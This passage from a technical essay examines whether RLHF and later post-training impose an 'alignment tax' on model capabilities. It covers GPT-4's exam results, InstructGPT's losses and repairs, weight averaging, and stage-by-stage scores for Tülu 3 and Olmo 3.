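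OpenAI didn't choose a margin, so we have to try several. For the average that counts exams equally, the 90% interval is −1.9 to +2.5 points. This shows that the two models are equivalent within three points but not within two, because we can't rule out a two-point gain. Only a loss would be an alignment tax, and we can rule out an average loss of more than 1.9 points at the 5% level. Counting questions equally gives almost the same limit, 1.8 points.

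The exam scores are good evidence against a large general tax. If RLHF had lowered GPT-4's average score by five points, this comparison would almost certainly have shown it. The scores can't rule out a loss of one point, even with the individual answers. By Singh's formula, showing equivalence within two points would take about 2,500 questions if the models disagreed on 16% of them and there was no true difference. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, so equivalence within one point would take about 9,900, three times as many as OpenAI used.

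The test could have missed much larger losses in particular abilities. The results of the six mathematics exams together are compatible with a loss of about eight points, and the result of a single 45-question exam can be compatible with a loss of 20 or more. A loss confined to one subject could be large enough for users to notice and still barely change the average, because losing ten points on one of the 28 exams would lower OpenAI's average by less than 0.4 points.

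## Did RLHF cost nothing, or was a loss repaired?

In the post announcing GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". This is a reason to doubt that RLHF does no harm to exam ability, even though the average scores before and after it are nearly equal.

OpenAI left this out of the technical report, so someone who read only the report would have no reason to think the result took any work.

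The remark implies that OpenAI had seen RLHF lower exam scores at least once and had found a way to prevent it. If so, 74.0% is the score of a model that OpenAI had repaired or protected from such a loss. In Leike's division, the tax would then have fallen on development and would not show in the scores. OpenAI did not say how large the loss had been, which model it had occurred in or what it had done about it.

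### How RLHF can lower a score

All of a language model's abilities depend on the same set of weights. Reinforcement learning changes those weights to raise the reward on its training prompts, which can weaken abilities that those prompts don't require. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model could get much worse at answering questions about a passage, or at reading French, with little loss of reward, because few of the training prompts required either skill. In a sample of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues classed 45.6% as requests to generate text and only 2.6% as questions about a supplied passage. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

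Training a model on the reward model's preferences can also make its exam answers worse. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The pumpkin would very likely explode, and an exam answer that hedged like this would lose marks.

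### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI had published a detailed case of such losses a year before GPT-4. Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and several versions of InstructGPT on public language tests. The table below gives the 175-billion-parameter models' results when the prompt included worked examples, as in the GPT-4 comparison.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
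|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

HellaSwag scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Translation uses BLEU, a similar measure for whole translations.

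Plain RLHF lowered the SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points and the translation score by a third. But it raised the score on RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, by about ten points, and it did not change the score on a test of recognising positive and negative film reviews.

A lower F1 score can reflect a change of style as well as a loss of ability. Even the version of InstructGPT in the last column trailed GPT-3 on DROP by 12 points when the prompt had no worked examples, but by only two when it had some. A model that has learned to converse may put the right answer in a full sentence, and the extra words lower its F1 score. Worked examples show that a short phrase is enough. The fall on SQuADv2 is harder to explain this way, because plain RLHF trailed GPT-3 by 21 points without examples and still by 18 with them.

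### The repair, term by term

To reverse the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to what the training maximises:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

E stands for an average. The first average contains the reward and the penalty for moving away from π₀, the model from the demonstration step. In the second, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text.

The penalty holds the model near π₀ only loosely. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training makes every token of a 100-token response about 1.65 times as likely as it was under π₀, the natural logarithm of the ratio for the whole response is about 50, and the penalty is about one point of reward. Such a change improves the training objective if it raises the reward by more than that. A one-point lead in reward corresponds to a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the response.

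The last term is ordinary next-token prediction. If a change to the weights makes the model worse at predicting a passage in French, log π(z) falls, and so does the objective, even if no customer ever writes in French. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response the model wrote. Plain RLHF uses the same objective with γ set to zero.

With the pretraining term, InstructGPT recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

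A model's average score can recover while a loss on one test remains. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the fall in a model's mean score across a set of general tests, and OpenAI also used mean scores to compare the two versions of GPT-4. Ouyang and colleagues ran eight language tests with worked examples. GPT-3 averages 63.1 on them, plain RLHF 56.1 and RLHF with the pretraining term 64.8. These averages are only a rough guide because they mix different kinds of score. By this definition, the model trained with the pretraining term had forgotten nothing, since its average was higher than GPT-3's, but it was still three points worse than GPT-3 at translating French.

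Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed the pretraining term and raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a likely explanation. This penalty compares the old and new models only on inputs from the current task, so it prevents forgetting only when those inputs resemble the ones from earlier tasks. A model can stay close to π₀ on requests for stories and emails while moving far from it on French news.

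The pretraining term doubled the training time. If computation rose roughly in proportion, the increase was still less than 1% of the computation OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Contractors liked the models with and without the term about equally. With TruthfulQA's standard question format, 75.2% of answers were both true and informative after plain RLHF, compared with 68.9% with the pretraining term and 25.1% for GPT-3. With one of the other prompts, the model trained with the pretraining term scored higher than the plain RLHF model.

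The repair also depended on when training stopped. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

OpenAI may have used the same repair on GPT-4, but this is conjecture. Leike had also co-led the InstructGPT team, so the people who aligned GPT-4 certainly knew about it. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it had applied the same RLHF process to GPT-4 as to GPT-3.5, but did not describe that process. Other kinds of effort would fit the remark equally well. OpenAI could have stopped training earlier, put more questions with definite answers into the feedback data, or tested many snapshots and kept one whose scores had held up. Its statement that it did no specific training for the exams rules out very little of this.

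### Do larger models lose less?

Perhaps the alignment tax affects only small models. The main evidence is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They applied RLHF to models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, without mixing in any pretraining text.

Bai and colleagues found "severe" alignment taxes in their small models on a wide variety of tests. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some. These results are averages over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion, and scores on the trivia test did not improve. The similar scores with worked examples are the closest parallel to OpenAI's result for GPT-4, and Bai and colleagues got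 them without any special step to repair a loss.

They also applied their usual RLHF, whose conversations contained almost no code, to models with extra training on Python. The small models got worse at programming and the large ones got better. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings, and the RLHF version still did better when each version used its best combination. RLHF probably drew out ability the model already had, because a base code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better still. But there was no sign that RLHF had eroded the 52-billion-parameter model's programming skill.

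InstructGPT's results suggest the opposite. This table shows how scores changed from GPT-3 to plain RLHF at each model size, with worked examples in the prompt, calculated from Ouyang and colleagues' published scores.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

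The largest model lost the most on all four tests, both in absolute terms and as a share of GPT-3's score. It was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest model, so size alone can't protect a model from such losses.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues did not test translation or reading comprehension, where InstructGPT's losses were worst. But both groups used HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved while plain RLHF lowered GPT-3's score.

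On HellaSwag, the demonstration step may have caused the loss. Training on demonstrations alone took GPT-3 from 79.1% to 74.1%, and Bai and colleagues skipped that step, using only a prompt trained into the model and then reinforcement learning. The demonstration step can't explain the losses on SQuADv2 or translation, where scores fell much further after reinforcement learning than after demonstrations. The comparison is also imprecise, because the RLHF models started from a separate, shorter run on the demonstrations that already had 10% pretraining text mixed in.

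A better-tuned 175-billion-parameter run might also have lost less, because Ouyang and colleagues searched a range of learning rates for their smaller models but could try only two for the largest. Bai and colleagues cautioned that their feedback may have suited large models better than small ones, because they had collected it on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. They also warned that their multiple-choice format helps large models and hurts small ones, which makes scores seem to improve with size more suddenly than they really do.

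### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how the loss grows during training. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions, then applied RLHF using Anthropic's published preference data and a simpler algorithm than PPO. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one a reward model scored highest.

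As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. So the size of the tax depended on when training stopped, and a single before-and-after comparison measures it at only one point in training.

Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies: stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, restricting which changes were possible, and training the model to imitate its earlier self. All of these reduced the forgetting but lost some reward.

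Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF had the best trade-off of the remedies and was also one of the simplest. If θ₀ is the weights before RLHF and θ is the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ. This takes no further training, so the developer can try several values of α in an afternoon. Lin and colleagues recommended α = 0.2, which by this formula keeps a fifth of the change that RLHF made to each weight.

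They compared averaging with InstructGPT's approach of replaying pretraining text, which they could do because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suggested that the replayed text, only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample to represent what the model had learned.

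When Lin and colleagues averaged the two models only in the layers nearest the input, the reward and the test scores both went up. They suggested that every task relies on similar low-level features, such as good representations of words, and that the two models have learned partly different ones. In their final method, they therefore use a separate α for each third of the network.

Lin and colleagues applied their method to Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had already aligned. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, common sense from 66.3% to 66.6% and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's responses to a reference model's 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. The gains were small but came without any loss of alignment. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their method had not fully eliminated the tax. They also measured the tax from the instruction-tuned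 model, so their figures exclude any abilities that the base model lost during instruction tuning.

Lin and colleagues list OpenAI's work on GPT-4 in their introduction among earlier studies that found forgetting after RLHF. The bracketed remark in the launch post would justify including it, but the published averages would not.

### Repairs since 2025

*RL's Razor* (2025) looks at why some training methods cause less forgetting than others. It reports that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty.

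The researchers trained a model on science questions in four ways, two using responses the model had just written and two using a fixed set of responses. All four could reach similar scores on the new task, but the methods that used the model's own responses changed the model much less and preserved more of its earlier abilities. Whether the model also learned from bad examples made little difference. A plausible reason is that a model's own responses are already likely under its current weights, so learning from them takes only small adjustments.

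*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller losses from reinforcement learning than from supervised training. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Models also forgot less under supervised training when the example responses came from a reinforcement-learning run. This change is easy for a developer to make because it alters only the source of the training examples.

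These findings fit GPT-3's loss on HellaSwag, which came from training on demonstrations, but not its losses on SQuADv2 and translation, which occurred while the model was learning from its own responses. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting in general and still cause a lot when the reward covers a narrow range of tasks.

Supervised training can also be made gentler by limiting how far each update can move the model, as PPO does. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model. Ordinary supervised training on a set of chat responses caused a "severe alignment tax" on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The version with limited updates largely preserved those abilities and left more room for preference training afterwards.

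Another group of methods restricts the direction of each update instead of its size. They are designed for safety training, which can lower the scores of reasoning models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) first finds the directions of weight change that affect performance on a sample of general tasks. If the columns of a matrix U hold those directions and g is the safety-training update, the method applies g − U(Uᵀg), which removes the part of g that lies along those directions. A small enough step then leaves performance on the sampled tasks almost unchanged. The developer has to recalculate U periodically, which adds some computation.

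*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea inside the network. The method records the inputs that each protected weight matrix receives on a general dataset and allows only changes to the matrix that leave its outputs on those inputs unchanged. The paper concludes that such updates do not degrade general capabilities. But the algebra protects the model only on inputs like those in the dataset, so the model can still forget French if the dataset contains none.

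*RL Forgets!* moves the penalty to text from the earlier task, where the forgetting happens, and compares the old and new models on that text. It proves that the loss of reward on the earlier task can't exceed a bound that depends on how much the models differ there. The developer must keep the old model running and have examples of the earlier task, which is manageable for one task but difficult for everything a model learned in pretraining.

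### Cheap at scale, or cheap because someone paid?

For GPT-4, the evidence favours the view that OpenAI had to work to prevent a loss. The launch post is the only direct evidence, and it contradicts the idea that a large model keeps its exam ability without such work. The InstructGPT paper shows that RLHF could seriously damage a model of 175 billion parameters and that OpenAI knew how to undo most of the damage. But the launch post's evidence is a single remark without figures, so the loss OpenAI prevented may have been one point or ten. Bai and colleagues also show that a large model can sometimes keep its abilities through RLHF without special protection.

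The two views hardly differ on the resources required. Neither InstructGPT's repair nor weight averaging takes much computation. They mostly take people's time, because somebody has to notice the loss, search for settings that reverse it and keep checking as training goes on.

The two explanations differ much more in what other developers can conclude. If size alone protected GPT-4, anyone who applies RLHF to a large enough model can expect a similar result. If OpenAI's effort protected it, the result depends on methods that OpenAI kept secret, and a less careful developer could run a similar procedure and get a worse model.

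The kind of effort OpenAI made also affects how much readers can infer from the exam scores about other abilities. Mixing in pretraining text protects the broad range of abilities that text covers. But if OpenAI chose among snapshots by their scores on exam-like questions, the exam averages could be equal while other abilities declined unnoticed. OpenAI must have been tracking exams or something close to them, since it knew that exam performance fell without effort.

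At least one loss remained despite the effort. In the same post, OpenAI reported that the base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and that post-training made the match worse.

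## What do the same comparisons show on later models and other tasks?

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's comparison on GPT-4 or extend it to other tasks, but some developers of later models are more open. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes a copy of its models from the end of each training stage. Anyone can test copies from two consecutive stages and see what the later stage changed.

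Ai2's models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests change by only a few points between the base model and the final one, much as GPT-4's did. Their math scores improve far more than GPT-4's, and some scores fall at one stage of training and recover at the next. Researchers have also reported that models trained with RLHF produce less varied output, but tests of this kind don't detect that loss.

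### From Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process for post-training Llama 3.1, a family of open base models from Meta.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the equivalent of InstructGPT's demonstration step. The model learns to imitate responses to about 939,000 prompts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Like a reward model, it fits the probability that response a is preferred to response b as σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). It needs no separate reward model because it sets r(x, y) to β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π₀ is the model from the SFT stage. Fitting r to the preferences therefore trains the language model directly, since r rises for a response only if that response becomes more likely. Lambert and colleagues also divide each log ratio by the length of the response.

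The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model gets a reward only when a program confirms that its answer is right or that it followed an instruction. Of the three stages, DPO is the most similar to GPT-4's RLHF, because it also trains the model on preferences.

The table gives scores for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues did not compare their scores with base-model scores, so the base column comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3.1 as a competitor to Ai2's own base models.

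| Test | Size | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, 57 subjects) | 8B | 67.6 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| | 70B | 80.1 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8B | 56.4 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| | 70B | 81.2 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8B | 19.2 | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | 70B | 40.2 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 8B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
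| | 70B | 78.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 8B | – | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| | 70B | – | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |

The base scores for MMLU are plain averages of four subject groups, and another weighting could move them by about a point. The first step in each row also compares scores from different sets of test formats, so small changes there mean little. Given these limits, knowledge scores barely changed in the smaller model and rose by about three points in the larger one.

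The 8B model's MATH score, by contrast, more than doubled, mostly during the SFT and DPO stages. Instruction following improved mainly at the DPO stage in the smaller model and hardly changed in the larger one.

The 70B model's DROP score fell three points at the DPO stage, with the test and its format unchanged. Plain RLHF had also lowered GPT-3's DROP scores, most at the largest size. A wordier style may again explain some of the decline.

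Lambert and colleagues also trained a 405-billion-parameter version. Its MATH score fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after preference training with DPO, then rose to 67.3 after the final stage, which rewards correct answers to verifiable problems. Comparing only the SFT and final models shows a gain of about four points but misses the drop after DPO.

The average score on six safety tests, however, was highest after SFT at all three sizes. It was lower in the final model, by one point at 405B and by six to eight points at the smaller sizes. So the later stages made these models better at mathematics and chat but undid some of the safety gains from SFT, which is the reverse of an alignment tax.

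### The same ability in a different format

These measurements give similar scores when repeated in the same format. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a later Ai2 model, includes a second set of scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The model scored 75.2 on GSM8K, compared with Ettinger and colleagues' 75.5, and 40.1 on MATH, compared with their 40.0.

Changing a test's format can move a model's score by tens of points. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. Gemma 3 27B, an open base model from Google, scored 12.4 when it had to write the answers and 95.8 on a multiple-choice version. The low score must have come from something about the written format rather than poor reading comprehension, because a much smaller Gemma model scored 71.5 on the written version.

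Lambert and colleagues say that many of the lowest scores in their comparison came from post-trained models that failed to follow the format of a few-shot prompt or repeated themselves. This probably explains why Alibaba's post-trained Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scored only 34.2 on DROP with three worked examples, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 54.4.

OpenAI's few-shot prompts may likewise have suited the RLHF version of GPT-4 less well than the base model. If so, the RLHF version's score of 74.0% understates its ability. The effect was probably small for multiple-choice questions, where a program added the words that lead into the answer.

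Ettinger and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they ran reinforcement learning on the Olmo 3 base model without SFT or DPO first. Simple prompts greatly outperformed the standard templates for post-trained models, because the base model had been trained on very little text with that special formatting.

These effects make it hard to compare a base model's score directly with the final model's. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the 7B Olmo 3 base model scored 63.5. The version trained to answer questions directly scored 51.0 after SFT, 69.3 after DPO and 71.2 at the end. The 32B models showed the same pattern, scoring 77.6, 69.0, 82.1 and 84.0 at the same stages. A likely explanation for the drop after SFT is that the SFT models, which Ettinger and colleagues tested without any worked examples, had not yet learned to reason at length before answering.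 It is less likely that SFT destroyed much of their reasoning ability and DPO restored it within a short training run.

### Which stage moves which score

Ettinger and colleagues made two kinds of model from each Olmo 3 base model. Instruct models answer directly, while Think models write out a long chain of reasoning first. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This time the reinforcement learning also covered general chat, with another model judging the responses.

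Each cell below lists the scores after those three stages, in order. The 32B Think column is for Olmo 3, the first released version, and the 32B Instruct column is for Olmo 3.1.

| Test | 7B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Instruct | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 |
| PopQA | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 |
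| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 |
| IFEval | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 |

Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests three times on 14 models to see how much the scores vary from run to run. The standard deviation was about 0.2 points for MMLU and PopQA, 0.3 for MATH and 0.9 for IFEval. These figures reflect only the randomness of the models' answers, not the choice of questions, but they show that most of the larger changes in the table are not due to that randomness.

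DPO produced the largest gains on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges responses to everyday requests. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gains in the Think models' instruction following, which DPO had slightly lowered. Both stages greatly improved the Instruct models' mathematics. The Think models had little room to improve on the MATH test because they already scored near the maximum after SFT.

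The most interesting result for GPT-4's exams is on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. The model must produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. After reinforcement learning, all four models did worse on PopQA, by about four points on average, while their scores on MMLU, which is multiple choice, rose by half a point on average. A developer who tested knowledge only by multiple choice would have missed the fall.

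The drop in PopQA scores after reinforcement learning may not be a loss of knowledge, though. DPO had raised all four scores by about four points, and it is hard to see how a model could learn thousands of obscure facts from pairs of better and worse responses to other prompts. From SFT to the final model, the average change is almost zero. DPO may have made the models more likely to guess or to give several possible answers, and reinforcement learning may have undone this. Tülu 3's scores partly fit this explanation. With worked examples in the prompt, its PopQA scores changed by no more than 0.2 points in the final stage at any size, but Tülu 3 was also trained differently.

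Default behaviour changed a score more starkly in the Instruct models. Ettinger and colleagues started from the Think model after its SFT stage, rather than directly from the base model, and trained it to give short answers. This lowered the 7B model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 69.6% to 6.7%. The ability gained in the Think stage was still of some use, because Instruct models that started this way scored an average of 3.3 points higher across ten tests than ones that skipped that stage. Later training stages brought the AIME score back up to 44.3%.

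Ai2 also tested the effect of safety data separately, which a comparison with the base model can't do. Before training Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used an Olmo 2 model to try adding one kind of data at a time to a basic mix of 100,000 SFT examples. For the Instruct mix, safety examples lowered the average of eight tests from 29.0 to 27.0, mostly because one coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. But adding instruction-following examples lowered that score almost as much, to 14.6. For the Think mix, safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9, mainly because AlpacaEval improved. These results don't clearly show any harm particular to safety examples. It looks more as if adding almost any data other than code dilutes the training in code.

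All these published scores come from models that their developers selected from a set of candidates. To choose the final Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues ranked the candidates by average score, then considered response length and informal tests of how they behaved in conversation. A training run that had badly damaged several abilities would not have made it into the table. The results therefore show what a careful developer can achieve, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when post-training is done without such checks.

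### Losses that developers accepted

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) openly reports a trade-off. Qwen3 can either reason at length or answer directly, and the last two of its four post-training stages taught it to combine the two modes and improved its general behaviour. After these stages, its reasoning-mode scores fell on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The developers suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened its specialised ability to solve hard problems, and they accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

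This resembles an alignment tax, though the developers gave up performance on hard problems for versatility rather than safety. Ai2 avoided part of this tradeoff by making separate Think and Instruct models, but it had to train and maintain both.

Ettinger and colleagues made a similar choice. The preferred responses in preference data tend to be longer, so DPO makes models wordier. To counter this in the Instruct models, they filtered the chat data so that the preferred and rejected responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model was more concise, and the researchers almost always liked it better in informal trials. However, it scored lower on MATH and AIME, where longer working helps.

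In this case the loss was temporary. After reinforcement learning, the concise model did better than one that had started with higher scores. Ettinger and colleagues guess that short responses made better use of the fixed length available in training. A comparison made right after DPO would have shown an alignment tax on mathematics, but reinforcement learning later more than made up for it.

More training can also undo an earlier gain. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on their 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, and from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

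This risk was already known from an earlier experiment on the 7B model, in which rewarding only instruction following lowered the AlpacaEval score and mixing in other kinds of task prevented the drop. The mixture also protected the 7B Think model in its final training, but it did not fully protect the 32B model. A broad mixture of tasks, like the pretraining text added to InstructGPT's training, helps only to the extent that it covers the abilities the model might lose.

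### Many good answers instead of one

Some tasks reward variety. A request for a short story has many good answers, and a person who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones. Statisticians often measure variety by entropy, which is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits for a model that gives answer i with probability pᵢ. A model that picks evenly among the whole numbers from 1 to 10 has an entropy of 3.3 bits. A model that picks 7 nine times out of ten, and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other nine numbers, has an entropy of 0.8 bits.

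RLHF has a built-in tendency to lower entropy. With InstructGPT's reward and penalty, and no pretraining term, the model that maximises the objective has probabilities proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose two stories are equally likely under π₀ and their rewards differ by 0.1. A contractor would choose the better story only about 52% of the time. But InstructGPT's β was 0.02, and exp(0.1/0.02) is about 148, so the ideal model under this objective would write the slightly better story 148 times as often as the other. Real training stops well before it reaches this limit, but nothing in the objective keeps the two stories' frequencies in line with people's nearly even preference.

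*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists low entropy among the limitations of RLHF models and cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues on how hard it is to get diverse responses from them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) concludes that base models do better on tasks that call for either quality. Randomness is the clearest case, because producing unpredictable numbers requires the spread of probabilities that preference training tends to remove.

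An exam score can fail to reflect this narrowing, or even rise because of it. Suppose an exam has ten questions with two possible answers each. On every question, a base model gives one answer with a probability of 70%, and that more likely answer is right on seven of the ten. RLHF then raises the probability of that same answer to 90% on every question.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each answer | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits |
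| Expected score, one answer per question | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| The same, at a temperature of 0.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Questions answered correctly at least once in ten tries | 9.9 | 9.0 |

These figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured in an experiment. The model has learned nothing and has lost almost half its entropy, but its exam score rises because it now gives its most probable answer more often, and that answer is usually right. At OpenAI's temperature of 0.3, most of this improvement disappears, and the scores before and after are nearly the same, because the low temperature already makes the base model favour its most probable answers.

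The model in the example also becomes overconfident, with 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that post-training made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable indicator of its accuracy.

The last row of the example shows pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When k is large, a model can score well even if it produces the right answer only occasionally, so pass@k can reveal a narrowing in the model's range of answers that single-attempt accuracy misses.

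Lambert and colleagues tested programming with pass@10 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The 8B Tülu 3 model's score fell from 86.2 after SFT to 83.9 after DPO, while its mathematics and knowledge scores rose. The drop could reflect a small loss of variety in the model's answers, but it amounts to only about four problems. The 70B model's score fell by half a point and the 405B model's rose by a point and a half, so the evidence for a general effect is weak.

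Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO lowered the entropy of the 7B Think model but improved its pass@k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for every k up to 32. DPO had apparently removed more bad attempts than good ones. Low entropy is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when a problem has one right answer and variety is useful only for finding it.

Like an exam score, pass@k doesn't measure variety, which matters when a user wants ideas for a story or a slogan. Ten identical correct answers score the same as ten different correct ones. Measuring variety requires many responses to the same open-ended request and some way of judging how different they are.

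The base model is again the difficult part of such a test. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the training stages of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using the same 263 prompts and sampling settings for every stage. For the base models, the researchers put three worked examples before each prompt. One version of the examples keeps the lists and bold or italic text, and the other presents the same content as plain prose.

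The two versions make it possible to separate what a base model writes about from the layout it copies. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to answer everything in bullet points could seem to have less varied ideas. Worked examples may still pull a base model's responses towards the examples and hide some of its natural variety, so the few-shot prompt that produces its best exam performance may not produce its widest range of responses.

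### How far GPT-4's result carries over

The closest comparison to GPT-4's near-zero average change is on MMLU, which, like OpenAI's exams, is multiple choice and covers many school and professional subjects. Using plain averages of the four subject groups for the base models, scores rose from base to final Instruct model by 1.5 points for Olmo 3 7B and nearly 4 for the 32B version, compared with 0.6 and 3.0 for the two Tülu 3 models. All four final models could also reason before answering, which may explain the gains. None of these results suggests that post-training damages broad academic knowledge.

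AGIEval is even closer in content to the exams GPT-4 took, because its English part includes questions from the LSAT and the SAT. The final stage of training raised the Olmo 3 Instruct models' AGIEval scores by less than half a point. The DPO stage raised them by about five points at 7B and eight at 32B. Gains that large would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's average for GPT-4, even given the uncertainty in that average.

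The later models differ most from GPT-4 in mathematics. Across its six mathematics exams, GPT-4 got the same number of questions right before and after RLHF, while Tülu 3 and the Olmo 3 models improved greatly. The developers had different aims. OpenAI reported no specific training for the exams, but more than a third of Tülu 3's SFT prompts are mathematics problems, and its final training stage rewards correct answers.

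This newer kind of post-training makes a before-and-after average harder to interpret as a measure of an alignment tax. When developers also train a model heavily on mathematics and code, a gain of 20 points on those tests can offset losses caused by the rest of the post-training. GPT-4 had few large gains that could have offset a loss of several points.

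## Do equal scores show that capabilities come from pretraining?

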